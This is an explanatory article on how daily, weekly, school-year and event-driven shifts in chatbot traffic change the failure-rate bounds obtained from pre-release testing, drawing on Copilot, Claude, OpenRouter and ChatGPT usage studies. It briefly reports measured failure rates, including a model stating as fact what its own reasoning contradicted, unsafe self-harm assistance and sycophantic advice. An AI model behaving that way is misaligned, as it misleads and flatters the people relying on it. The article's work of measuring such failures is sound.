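# Seasonal and event-driven cycles in language model traffic, and what they mean for failure-rate bounds

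## How request patterns change over time and what a failure-rate bound covers

A developer tests a language model on 30,000 random requests from a quiet month and finds no failures. Some months later, during an election week, one in twenty requests to the same model concerns voting, up from one in a thousand in the quiet month. The test contained only about thirty voting questions, too few to show how often the model gives a wrong deadline or polling place.

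What people ask language models changes with the calendar and the news. Traffic means the requests that users and programs send to a deployed model. Volume is the number of requests in a period, on all topics or on one. A topic share is the fraction of a period's requests that are about a given topic, and the request mix is the set of all topic shares in that period. Volume and share can move in opposite directions. If total traffic triples over a year while the share of homework questions halves, the model receives 50% more homework questions than before.

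### Cycles, events and trends

A periodic cycle is a change in traffic that recurs on a known calendar, such as weekends, school terms or tax deadlines. A transient event is a short-lived change caused by something in the world, such as a war or an attack, and its date may be unknown in advance. Elections share features of both, because their dates are known long before but the questions people ask depend on the campaign. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) list world events and seasonal variation among the reasons why past requests used for testing may differ from those a new model will receive. They also list new applications and new third-party tools, whose effects may last longer than a few weeks.

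Lasting trends are changes that do not reverse. They matter here only as a confounder, because a comparison of one spring with the following autumn reflects both the season and the trend. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) gives an example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Writing tasks made up about a third to a half of monthly conversations through much of 2023 and early 2024, and conversational, reflective and personal topics made up a larger share afterwards.

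Some apparent trends come from the way the data arise. In the larger WildChat release, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found a steep rise after September 2024 in "templated" conversations, which are those in groups of at least 100 that open with the same 500 characters. Such exact repetition probably comes from programs, and including it in a topic count can make a change in automated use look like a change in what people want to know. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase could come from changes in the model, in users' trust in it, or in who leaves feedback, and the data do not separate these causes.

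A cycle should return on the same dates the next year, so distinguishing it from a trend takes at least two years of data or a comparison group that follows a different calendar.

### Failure rates and upper confidence bounds

A failure is a response that breaks a stated standard, for example a wrong voting deadline or an unsafe reply to a person in crisis. The failure rate is the probability that a request drawn at random from a specified set of traffic produces a failure. This rate is small for many kinds of failure. Williams and colleagues measured OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on ordinary ChatGPT conversations over two weeks of March 2026, using another model to grade the replies. They found that 3.7 replies per 100,000 gave unsafe assistance involving self-harm, 110 contained disallowed sexual content, and 322 presented something as fact although the model's reasoning indicated otherwise.

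When failures are rare, a test of moderate size often finds none. If 3.7 replies in 100,000 are failures, a random sample of 10,000 replies contains none about seven times in ten. A tester who sees no failures can work out how high the rate could plausibly be, but cannot conclude that it is zero.

Call the failure rate p. One random request then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

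(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The exact solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is approximately 3/n.

This is the "rule of three". Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who were then publishing series of keyhole operations with no catastrophic blood vessel injuries. The rule gave upper limits of 0.4% to 12% for the injury rate, depending on the number of patients in each series. The approximation is close even in small samples. For 20 patients it gives 15%, compared with an exact limit of 14%.

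For the developer with 30,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may be well below it. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests has about a 3 in 4 chance of passing all 30,000 tests, while one that fails once in 5,000 has about a 1 in 400 chance. The "95%" means that if many testers each drew fresh random requests and computed a bound this way, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or above the true rate. It does not mean that this model's rate has a 95% probability of being below 1 in 10,000. Calculating that probability would require an assumption about how likely each possible rate was before testing.

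The same reasoning extends to tests that find failures. The bound is then the failure rate at which a test would produce that many failures or fewer only 5% of the time. One failure in 30,000 requests raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. This way of calculating the bound is called the Clopper–Pearson method, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to harmful model outputs.

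Making a failure-rate bound ten times lower takes ten times as many tests without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that reliability engineers have known about this difficulty for decades. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a test of 1 million. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10 million would take 30 million conversations without a failure.

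### The traffic that the bound covers

The derivation assumes the same failure rate p for all n requests, and p depends on both the model and the traffic. The bound therefore covers only the kind of traffic the tester sampled. If the tester sampled a quiet month, the bound of 1 in 10,000 applies only to requests like that month's.

Engineers who certify safety systems state this condition explicitly. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) discusses the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. At the British power station Sizewell B, testers put such a system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. The international standard for this kind of test, IEC 61508, assumes that the simulated emergencies have the same distribution as the real ones, that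 the test runs are independent, and that the tester can detect every failure. If the two distributions differ, the ordinary bound no longer applies.

Bishop and Povyakalo calculate how much a failure-rate bound can change when real use no longer matches the test mix. Their example has 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five classes of emergency, with only six tests in the rarest class. As long as real emergencies follow the test mix, the 95% bound is about 1 in 1,000. If the rarest class grows from 0.2% of emergencies to 10.2%, the bound rises to about 40 in 1,000. It rises this much because six tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in that class, which has little effect on the overall bound while the class is rare.

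The same calculation applies to the election week. Thirty voting questions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate on voting of up to about 9.5%. With voting at 5% of traffic, the overall bound is about 1 in 210, nearly fifty times the developer's figure for the quiet month. The model may do much better, but the test cannot establish that.

Methods built for language models require the same condition. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next request exposes a kind of failure that testing has not found. Its basic guarantee requires independent requests from the fixed distribution that the model will face after release. The paper extends this guarantee to cases where the test mix differs from the deployment mix in a known way. A developer can estimate that difference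 for an election from requests during the last one, but may have little data to estimate it for an attack that has not happened.

A failure-rate bound also covers only the kinds of traffic that were sampled. The ChatGPT sample of Williams and colleagues leaves out business accounts, requests from outside programs and conversations with attached files, so failure rates measured on it apply only to the remaining traffic.

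### The failure rate in one period

The failure rate in a period is a weighted average over topics:

F(t) = Σ_k w_k(t) × p_k(t)

Here F(t) is the failure rate in period t, w_k(t) is the share of topic k in that period, p_k(t) is the failure rate within that topic, and Σ_k sums over all topics. Bishop and Povyakalo use the same average, with classes of emergency in place of topics.

A period can be worse than the one before it in two ways. The mix can move towards topics on which the model fails more often, or the model can fail more often on the same topic. Invented figures for the election case show both:

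| Period | Share of voting questions | Failure rate on voting | Failure rate on everything else | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet month | 0.1% | 2% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 in 10,000 |
| Election week, new mix only | 5% | 2% | 1 in 100,000 | 10.1 in 10,000 |
| Election week, new mix and more failures on voting | 5% | 4% | 1 in 100,000 | 20.1 in 10,000 |

A model with the quiet-month failure rate passes 30,000 random tests without a failure about 40% of the time, so the developer's clean result would be unsurprising. The bound of 1 in 10,000 would hold for that month. In the election week, the change in the mix of questions alone raises the failure rate to ten times the bound, even though the model answers each kind of question as well as before. The last row adds a change within the topic. Voting questions might become harder because a court has just moved a deadline or because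 users repeat a new rumour.

A developer who already has a good estimate of the failure rate for each topic can account for a new mix of topics by changing the weights on those estimates. If the model has started to fail more often within a topic, the old measurements do not help and the developer needs to run new tests.

Failure rates differ enough between topics that the mix of topics affects the overall rate. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people sought advice on their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of all these conversations, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations and contributed 3 of the 9 percentage points. If their share doubled and no topic's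 own rate changed, the overall rate would rise to about 11%. The contrast between topics is wider across Claude's traffic as a whole. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. Their main sample covers 12 to 19 December 2025, and the average would be higher in a week with less programming, even if Claude behaved identically.

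Williams and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of the mix by itself. They had GPT-5.4 write replies to two sets of conversations, one from its own period in March 2026 and one sampled between 11 December and 31 January, during an earlier model's period. Across 20 kinds of failure, the rates for the two sets differed by at most about 2.5-fold, a modest change compared with the one in the invented election week. But the comparison pools all topics and does not isolate any event, so it could easily miss a large change in one small topic.

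An observed rise is harder to divide between the two causes than it looks from the formula. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) examines a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. The model was trained in West Virginia, where it was right for 70% of people, but it was right for only 61% in Maryland. The drop could be because Maryland has more people of the kinds the model already predicted poorly, or because similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states. Cai and colleagues can compare the states directly only for kinds of people who are common in both. Traffic has the same limitation. If a war begins in June, requests about it have no failure rate from May to compare with.

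Even with complete figures, the split depends on the order of calculation. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) changes the mix first, at the old failure rates, and then changes the failure rates. On the invented figures, this attributes 9.8 of the additional 19.8 failures per 10,000 to the mix and 10 to worse answers on voting. Reversing the order attributes 19.6 to the mix and 0.2 to worse answers. The split also depends on how narrowly the topics are defined. If users move from asking how elections work to asking where they can vote tomorrow, the change appears as a higher failure rate when both questions fall under a single "voting" topic, but as a change in the mix when they are separate topics.

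The rate for a whole year follows from the period rates. Each period contributes its volume times its failure rate, and the sum divided by the year's total volume is the annual rate:

F(year) = Σ_t V(t) × F(t) / Σ_t V(t)

where V(t) is the volume in period t. An annual bound is an upper confidence bound on this average, and a per-period bound is one on F(t) for a single month or election fortnight, which usually takes many more tests in total if every period is to have its own. Stratification means dividing traffic into groups, by period or by topic, and sampling or bounding each group separately.

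Suppose that 51 weeks of a year have the quiet-month failure rate of 0.3 in 10,000 and the election week has a rate of 20.1 in 10,000, all with equal volume. The annual rate is then about 0.7 in 10,000. An annual bound of 1 in 10,000 would be correct for that year, even though the election week's rate was about twenty times the bound. If the election week also had twice the usual volume, the annual rate would rise to just over 1 in 10,000. A plain average of the 52 weekly rates would stay at about 0.7 in 10,000, because it weights every week equally.

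## Hours, weekends and calendar dates in company conversation logs

Companies that run chatbots have the most direct evidence of how the request mix changes, because their logs record the date and time of every conversation. Microsoft and Anthropic have each published a large study of their logs. Both found clear daily and weekly cycles, and Anthropic also found a spike on the day of the American tax deadline.

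### Daily and weekly cycles in Copilot

Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, studied 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. They drew about 144,000 conversations at random each day from 7 January to 25 September 2025, leaving out anyone signed in with a business or school account. An automatic classifier gave each conversation one of 30 topics, including "Health and Fitness", "Programming" and "No Topic", which covers exchanges too short or vague to place. In a companion post of the same title, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) explain that the system takes the topic from a summary of the conversation.

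A daily sample of this size is large enough to track small topics. A topic with a 0.1% share appears about 144 times a day, and chance alone would usually keep the count between about 120 and 168. In a single hour it appears only about six times, so hourly patterns show up only in averages over many days. The sample contains no information about traffic volume because its size stayed nearly constant. A day with twice the usual traffic supplied about as many conversations as any other.

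On desktop computers, "Work and Career" overtakes "Technology" as the most common topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and education and science also become more common in those hours. On phones, entertainment drops during the working day and recovers in the evening. "Religion and Philosophy" becomes more common through the night until dawn. On phones, it was among the ten most common topics in June but not in July.

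The weekly cycle is clearest in programming and games. In August, which had five weekends, programming was the more common topic on weekdays and games at weekends. In February, "Personal Growth and Wellness", which includes mental health, rose in the days before Valentine's Day, and "Relationships" spiked on the day itself. Health was the most common topic on phones at every hour and in every month.

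### Why ranks say little about shares

Costa-Gomes and colleagues report these results as ranks, from 1 (the most common topic) to 30 (the least common). The failure rate in a period depends on each topic's share of conversations, and a topic's rank only loosely limits its share. Suppose that relationships make up 2% of conversations and rank tenth, while the ninth topic makes up 5%. If the share for relationships doubles to 4%, they still rank tenth. When several topics have nearly equal shares, though, a rise from 2.0% to 2.2% can move a topic up several places.

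The most common of 30 topics must have a share of at least one thirtieth, or 3.3%, but its share could be far higher. For example, health could make up 5% of phone conversations at noon and 20% at 3 a.m. and rank first both times. The paper treats health as the one subject without a daily rhythm, but the ranks it reports are compatible with a strong one. The size of the Valentine's Day spike is unknown for the same reason.

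The study covers nine months, or about 260 days and 37 weeks, so daily and weekly cycles could repeat many times, which a gradual trend could not produce. A trend could not produce a one-day peak on 14 February either, although one February is not enough to show that the peak returns every year. Seasonal changes are much harder to identify because the data cover less than a year.

Programming was much more common in January than in September, while "Society, Culture, and History" gained the most. Costa-Gomes and colleagues think that existing users broadened their habits and that newer users were less technical. They also cite OpenAI figures showing that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of ChatGPT use in a year. Both point to a trend, but part of the fall in programming could be seasonal, and only data from a second January could show how much. Science and language learning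 also lost ground in the summer months, which fits the school holidays but could equally be part of the longer shift. The classifier's "No Topic" label also became much rarer over the year, which raises the combined share of the other 29 topics even if nobody's interests changed.

### Weekends and hours in Claude's traffic

Anthropic's *Cadences* report of June 2026 gives actual shares for some of these cycles. Earlier editions in the same series, the Anthropic Economic Index, each drew on a seven-day sample. The March edition, which also found a fall in coursework, used conversations from 5 to 12 February (Anthropic, 2026). A full week averages over the weekly cycle correctly, but it can easily miss an annual event. A seven-day window placed at random has only about a 2% chance of including 14 or 15 April, the two busiest days for tax questions. For *Cadences*, Anthropic sampled conversations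 every day and could follow them hour by hour.

In Claude's chat product and in Cowork, which handles longer tasks, personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. The share of business correspondence, marketing copy and slide decks fell at weekends, while the share of emotional support, medical questions and investment advice rose. The shift was largest in high-income countries. Claude Code, a programming tool, had less personal use overall but a similar weekly pattern. Requests about data storage and the internal design of software fell at weekends, and those about games and automated trading rose. The August data from Copilot showed a similar pattern, with different users and a different classifier.

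On weekends, conversations shift from work to leisure, and the mix of work-related topics also changes. Conversations about starting a business peaked on Saturday and Sunday, while requests for help with job applications fell. The work tasks people brought to Claude on nights and weekends were more often those of highly paid occupations, even after Anthropic excluded computing and mathematical jobs.

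If every day had equal volume, personal use would average about 39% over the week, and its weekend share would be about a quarter above that average. A failure that occurred at a constant rate in personal conversations and never in others would be about 1.4 times as common per conversation at weekends as on weekdays. This change is modest, but it could be larger for particular topics, because emotional support and medical questions may rise by much more than personal use as a whole. *Cadences* names these topics but does not state their shares.

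The hourly results compare each topic's share at a given hour with its average share. Recipes reach 2.3 times their average at 6 p.m. local time. Requests for news peak at 7 a.m., and business correspondence peaks slightly between 10 and 11 a.m. Requests for sleep advice peak at about 5 a.m.

A peak in a topic's share of traffic need not be a peak in its volume. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, analysed 14.65 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Just under half of the conversations about medical, legal, financial and government matters took place outside the hours of 9 to 5 on weekdays. Office hours make up only 40 of the week's 168 hours, so the number of these conversations per hour was over three times as high in office hours as outside them. Medical questions can take a larger share of traffic at weekends, as they do at Anthropic,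 and still arrive in smaller numbers. The overall failure rate depends on the share, while the number of people who receive a bad answer also depends on the volume.

### The tax deadline and the width of the window

Most Americans must file their income tax returns by 15 April. Anthropic found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April 2026 as on the average day in May. They stayed about as common on 15 April, then fell sharply on 16 April.

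Monthly figures from the same programme show a much smaller peak. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's publicly released data, reports that 0.34% of conversations were about taxes in April and 0.14% in May, a ratio of about 2.4.

The two figures are compatible because a month's average mixes the peak with ordinary days. Suppose that a topic has h times its usual share for d days and its usual share for the rest of a window of D days. If volume is the same every day, its average share over the window is

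1 + (h − 1) × d/D

times the usual share. Two days at eight times the usual share raise the average for a 30-day month to only 1 + 7 × 2/30, or about 1.5 times the usual level. The observed ratio of 2.4 is higher, so tax questions must also have been common on other days in April. With May's share at 0.14%, the peak share is about 1.12%. The two peak days then account for 22% of April's tax conversations, and the other 28 days have an average share of 0.28%, twice that of May.

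The published figures do not give the share for each day, but a simple assumption fills the gap. If the tax share was back at May's level from 16 April onwards, it must have averaged about 0.45% from 1 to 13 April. The peak then shrinks as the window widens:

| Window | Average tax share | Multiple of May's share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | 1.12% | 8.0 |
| 9 to 15 April | 0.64% | 4.6 |
| 2 to 15 April | 0.55% | 3.9 |
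| All of April | 0.34% | 2.4 |
| April and May | 0.24% | 1.7 |
| Whole year, if every other month is like May | 0.16% | 1.1 |

A yearly average hides most of the rise in tax questions around the filing deadline. If Claude answered a hypothetical 2% of tax questions wrongly, tax errors would affect 2.2 in 10,000 conversations on 14 April, 0.7 in 10,000 across April and 0.3 in 10,000 across the year.

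This comparison assumes that the daily and monthly figures describe the same users, but they may not. Anthropic charts the United States and the rest of the world separately but does not say which one the factor of eight describes. Free Systems studies American use but describes its tax figures only as shares of conversations with Claude. If the factor of eight covers only Americans and the monthly shares cover everyone, people with other tax deadlines lower the monthly peak, and the window explains only part of the gap between 8 and 2.4. The two sources may also group tax topics differently, so the middle rows of the table are approximate. The monthly average must still be lower than the daily peak, because the share fell sharply on 16 April.

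Web searches suggest that the spike is annual, though data from one April cannot show this. Garcia (2025) reported in *Nothing like the last minute! Tax-related searches are spiking in the U.S* that Google searches for "how to file a tax extension" rose 170% in the week before the 2025 deadline, and that searches for "tax advisor" usually peak in February. The months before April probably have more tax questions than May, so the true yearly average is likely somewhat higher than the one in the table.

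A short sample can also make an annual peak look like ordinary use. Iscenko and colleagues used only data from 6 to 19 April 2026, a period that includes the tax deadline. They compared each activity's share of Americans' conversations with its share of the time Americans reported in a national survey. For "Government services and civic obligations", the share of conversations was almost twenty times the share of time. The largest parts of that category were obtaining licences and paying taxes, fines or fees.

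Some of that factor of twenty may come from the dates. On the assumptions behind the table, the tax share of Claude's traffic over the same fortnight would be about 3.3 times May's. If taxes made up half of Google's government category in those two weeks and were three times as common as usual, an ordinary fortnight would give a factor of about 13. People would still use Gemini for government matters far more than the time they spend on them would suggest. A developer who treated this fortnight as typical in a failure-rate test would give tax questions too much weight for most of the year and too little for 14 April.

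### Labelling errors and differences between companies

Every share reported in these studies depends on a classifier. Iscenko and colleagues tested theirs on artificial conversations with known categories. It distinguished work from other uses correctly 93.7% of the time. For groups of similar conversations unrelated to work, it chose the right one of 17 broad categories 73% of the time, but the right one of 456 narrow categories only 24% of the time. Human raters accepted 92% of the narrow labels on real data as reasonable, partly because many of the categories overlap. Broad patterns such as the weekend rise in personal use are therefore fairly reliable, but counts of a narrow topic such as voting deadlines could be badly wrong.

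Errors of this kind tend to make peaks in rare topics look smaller. If a classifier recognises a fraction s of the conversations on a topic and wrongly adds a fraction f of all other conversations, a true share w appears as

s × w + f × (1 − w)

If a topic's true share rises eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%, a classifier that finds 80% of its conversations and mislabels one in a thousand of the others will measure only about a fourfold rise, from 0.18% to 0.74%. False labels make up more than half of the count on ordinary days but a small part of it at the peak. If the tax classifier makes similar errors, the true rise on 14 April was more than eightfold. This assumes constant error rates. If the classifier became more likely to label general money questions as tax questions in April, it would exaggerate the peak instead.

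The timing of a cycle is more likely than its size to carry over from one chatbot to another, because shares measured at one company may not apply elsewhere. Only about 14% of conversations in the Gemini app and Google's AI search mode were about work, under a definition that leaves out study and job-seeking. Claude's weekend shift towards personal use is about 15 percentage points. A drop of that size in Google's work share would take it from about 18% of conversations on weekdays to about 3% at weekends.

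Outside researchers have few ways to check these results. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data on real use and often publish analyses of their own questions. Public collections of conversations are open to anyone but contain a larger proportion of casual use.

The Copilot and Claude studies also describe how often people raise each topic without grading the answers, and a failure rate requires both. People who write to Claude on 14 April may be in a hurry, and more of them may ask about extensions and penalties than in May. *Cadences* gives no figures on whether Claude answers those questions less accurately.

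## Student use across the school year

Homework should produce one of the largest annual cycles in chatbot traffic, because students in the same country have most of their holidays at the same time. The best-known evidence for this cycle comes from visits to a website, or from the amount of text that passed through a service used largely by software developers, rather than from counts of homework requests.

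### Website visits in 2023

In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, visits to its website fell for the first time. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated the fall at 9.7% worldwide and 10.3% in the United States. François Chollet, a software engineer at Google, thought the reason was that school had ended and children were probably playing Minecraft instead of doing homework (Pastis, 2023, *ChatGPT suddenly ‘isn’t booming anymore,’ Google A.I. researcher says*). Google searches for Minecraft had risen while searches for ChatGPT fell.

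Part of the drop in visits from May to June occurred because June is one day shorter. Visits per day fell by only about 6.7%. Visit counts also don't show what visitors asked.

Growth makes the number harder to interpret. Chollet argued that rapid adoption usually hides seasonal dips, and took the fall as a sign that ChatGPT's adoption was stagnating. The change from one month to the next combines the two effects:

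1 + observed change = (1 + growth) × (1 + seasonal effect)

The seasonal effect on June's visits was about −14% if adoption alone would have added 5%, and −9.7% if adoption had stopped. If people were already losing interest, it could have been zero. Data from a single June cannot distinguish these cases. Traffic was rising again by mid-September, which fits the holiday theory but does not show that the returning visitors were students.

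### Token counts from OpenRouter

The theory resurfaced in August 2025, when Futurism, a technology news site, cited larger numbers from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Use is measured in tokens, pieces of text about four English characters long. OpenAI's models handled 97.4 billion tokens through OpenRouter on 27 May 2025. They averaged 79.6 billion a day in May and 36.7 billion in June, a fall of 54%. Use stayed low throughout July, according to *ChatGPT use is picking up again* (Giles, 2025). It reached 78.3 billion tokens on 18 September, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT registers huge surge in traffic as schools (and classes) resume* (2025) linked the rise to the new school year.

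These numbers come from OpenRouter, which people who open ChatGPT do not go through, though all three articles present them as ChatGPT use. OpenRouter's customers choose a model themselves and often connect it to their own software. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found in OpenRouter's records that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% late in the year. Among models whose weights anyone can download, over half of the tokens went to role-playing, and education had a small share.

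OpenRouter's topic labels cannot show how homework requests changed that spring either. Consistent labelling began only in May 2025, so the labels don't cover an ordinary term before the supposed peak. They also cover only about 0.25% of requests, from customers who agreed to the analysis in return for a discount.

Measuring traffic in tokens gives long requests more weight than short ones. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming requests routinely contain more than 20,000 tokens of input. A company that has a model read a million documents of that length every day uses 20 billion tokens, nearly half of the difference between the May and June averages. If the company finishes the job or switches to another company's model, the total drops as it would if many students had left.

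A single model probably caused much of the May peak. DataFunTalk's *What 2025's AI API Market Data Reveals* describes use of GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, as volatile, with a spike in May. It offers OpenAI's marketing as a guess at the cause, which would make the spike unrelated to schools. It also puts OpenRouter's total at around 2 trillion tokens a week after the first quarter, with no further significant growth. The commentary is brief and has no daily figures for each model, so it cannot show how much of the peak came from GPT-4o-mini.

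The mix of models had changed by September. GPT-4.1 mini processed 26.9 billion of the 78.3 billion tokens, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, processed 18.7 billion. GPT-5's tokens equal 45% of the increase over June's daily average, although some of its users must have switched from older models. The September count also covers a single busy Thursday, while June's average includes weekends.

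The sudden drop in early June also fits the academic calendar poorly, because many American universities finish their spring exams before 27 May and schools close on dates spread over several weeks. People with office jobs use language models less at weekends too, so the weekend dips that Futurism noted during the school year don't point specifically to students.

### OpenAI's counts of classwork messages

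OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports that messages about classwork and homework in the United States peak at more than 460 million a week during the school year and still exceed 180 million a week in the summer months.

If both figures are close to the true counts, coursework falls by about 61% from its busiest week to a summer week. A fall of that size could reduce total tokens by 54% only if coursework had made up nearly nine-tenths of the May total, which makes the student explanation of the OpenRouter figures very hard to believe.

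The fall from an ordinary term week is probably smaller than 61%, because OpenAI compares summer with a peak. But if ChatGPT gained users between spring and July, the summer count includes people who were not using it during term, and the fall for any fixed group of users would be larger.

The full report describes its method only as a "privacy-preserving analysis" of ChatGPT users. It does not define a homework message or give an error rate. It also labels the term-time messages "classwork and homework" but the summer ones "coursework-related". If the second label is broader, the summer drop looks smaller than it was. For example, messages from an adult teaching themselves statistics in July might count under one label but not the other.

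People aged 18 to 21 made up around 25% of users and 30% of messages in the homework analysis. The rest presumably include school pupils, older students and parents, whose calendars differ. OpenAI's regular public data series, Signals, excludes users who declare an age under 18 (OpenAI, 2026). If the homework counts do the same, they miss most high-school pupils who gave their real age, and the true cycle could be larger.

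The Signals report charts each age group's share of messages as a 28-day moving average. This would flatten the peak of an exam week, so the report does not show how use changed from week to week between the two figures.

OpenAI also reports that homework activity climbs on Sunday evenings. Its hourly chart covers 5 January to 19 July 2026, so it includes both term time and the first weeks of summer. The caption describes a percentage of messages "in a given hour", which could mean homework's share of all messages sent in that hour. If so, part of the Sunday evening rise could come from people sending fewer messages about work.

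Weekly patterns differ among students. Schaaff, Stierstorfer and Hekkel (2026), in *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education*, analysed the logs of an assistant at a German distance-learning university, with a sample of 76,485 students. Use was highest on Tuesdays, lowest on Sundays, and peaked at around 11 a.m. About half of these students were enrolled part-time, and the average user was nearly 29. The study covers only February 2025, which they chose partly to reduce seasonal distortion. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, found heavy evening and night use in computer science courses with about 2,000 students. A Sunday-evening peak therefore seems to come from people with lessons or deadlines on Monday, and a developer whose users are mostly adult learners probably won't see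 one.

### Exam weeks in student chat logs

Logs from individual students and courses can show the weeks missing from OpenAI's two figures. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates sent between December 2022 and January 2024. Futurism cites this research as evidence that use drops during spring break and summer. The messages are better evidence than OpenRouter's totals because they come from known students using ChatGPT, but a few heavy users could determine the pattern in a group of 36.

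Course assistants have shown much sharper peaks. Dange and Lopez (2026), in *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education*, studied an optional assistant in a physics course at the University of Texas at Arlington. The assistant's busiest days in early September 2024 had 16 and 19 requests. Daily requests reached 57 around 20 September, during the quantum mechanics module, and 92 on 26 September, the day of the first exam.

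The largest comparison of courses, *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026), analysed 500 conversations from five tools. Four were optional teaching assistants designed to give hints and ask questions instead of simply supplying answers. One of them, a molecular biology tutor, had 59.7% of its semester's use in a single exam week. The most evenly used of the four still had 41.1% in its busiest week. However, use of the fifth tool, StudyChat, an unrestricted assistant in a computer science course, had no significant spikes.

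Restrictions may cause the spikes, but the tools also differed in how teachers used them. StudyChat was part of the weekly assignments, so students had a reason to open it every week. The other tools were not, and many students turned to them only before an exam. Kobler and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how teachers used the tools. Only one tool was unrestricted, and it came from a different course, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

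The 59.7% figure also needs adjusting for how long the tool was available. The biology tutor covered only weeks 7 to 12 of its course. If students had it for seven weeks, including the exam week, even use would put 14% in each week, and the 59.7% peak was about four times that. For a tool available for 13 weeks, even use would put 7.7% in each week, and a peak of 41.1% is more than five times that. On these assumptions, the 41.1% peak was sharper than the 59.7% peak relative to even use, although it was the smallest peak share.

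ChatGPT is unrestricted, like StudyChat, but students choose when to use it, as they did with the optional tutors. It also receives questions from thousands of courses whose exams fall on different dates, which makes its total use more even. Suppose every course has 60% of its use in one exam week and 3.3% in each of 12 other weeks, so its peak is 18 times an ordinary week. If the courses' exams are spread evenly over five weeks, each of those weeks has 14.7% of the combined use, which is 4.4 times an ordinary week.

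Students also write differently under pressure. Kobler and colleagues found that, in the optional tools, messages became 36% to 96% shorter during assessment periods and signs of panic became more common. A developer who tests a model on coursework questions from the middle of term therefore has too few exam-week questions, and most of the questions in the test differ from those students send in exam week.

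### A comparison between countries

School calendars differ between countries, so researchers can separate the effect of a holiday from a longer-term trend. Anthropic compared conversations with Claude in November 2025 with those from 5 to 12 February 2026 and found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations. The share fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on break, and by 5 points in countries where term was in progress.

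The 5-point fall cannot come from a break in those countries. It shows how much coursework might have declined in any case, and the remaining 7 points in the other countries could then be the effect of the break. Let B be that effect, and let T be the change that would have happened without a break:

- Countries on break: T(break) + B = −12
- Countries in term: T(term) = −5

Subtracting the second line from the first gives B + T(break) − T(term) = −7, so the 7-point gap measures the effect of the break only if coursework's share would have changed by the same number of points in both groups without the break.

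New users are the clearest threat to this condition. Anthropic reports that sign-ups rose from around February and brought in more casual users, who lower the share of coursework by asking about other things. The sample also overlapped with the company's Super Bowl advertisements, which attracted many first-time users. The Super Bowl is mainly an American event, and American schools and universities are in term in early February. If the advertisements caused 2 of the 5 points in the term countries and had no effect elsewhere, the break's true effect was 9 points instead of 7. If casual users arrived faster in the countries on break, the true effect was smaller than 7 points.

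How much of the fall the break explains also depends on coursework's starting share in each group of countries. The published falls of 12 points in countries on break, 5 in other countries and 7 overall are consistent if countries on break supplied about two-sevenths of all conversations. If coursework made up 25% of conversations in the countries on break in November, it must have made up about 16.6% in the others for the average to be 19%. A fall of 5 points from 16.6% is a 30% reduction, and the same proportional reduction would take 7.5 points from the countries on break. The break would then explain only the remaining 4.5 points of their 12-point fall.

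The comparison also depends on where each country was in its school year in November. If the countries on break had been close to exams, the gap includes the end of an exam peak as well as the start of a holiday.

Even with these doubts, this is the best available evidence that school breaks change the request mix, because a worldwide trend in Claude's use cannot by itself explain why the share fell more than twice as much in one group of countries. It also shows that the break was not the main cause of the overall fall. If the break caused the whole 7-point gap between the groups and affected two-sevenths of conversations, it lowered the worldwide share by about 2 points. The other 5 points came from something that happened in both groups.

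### The denominator effect

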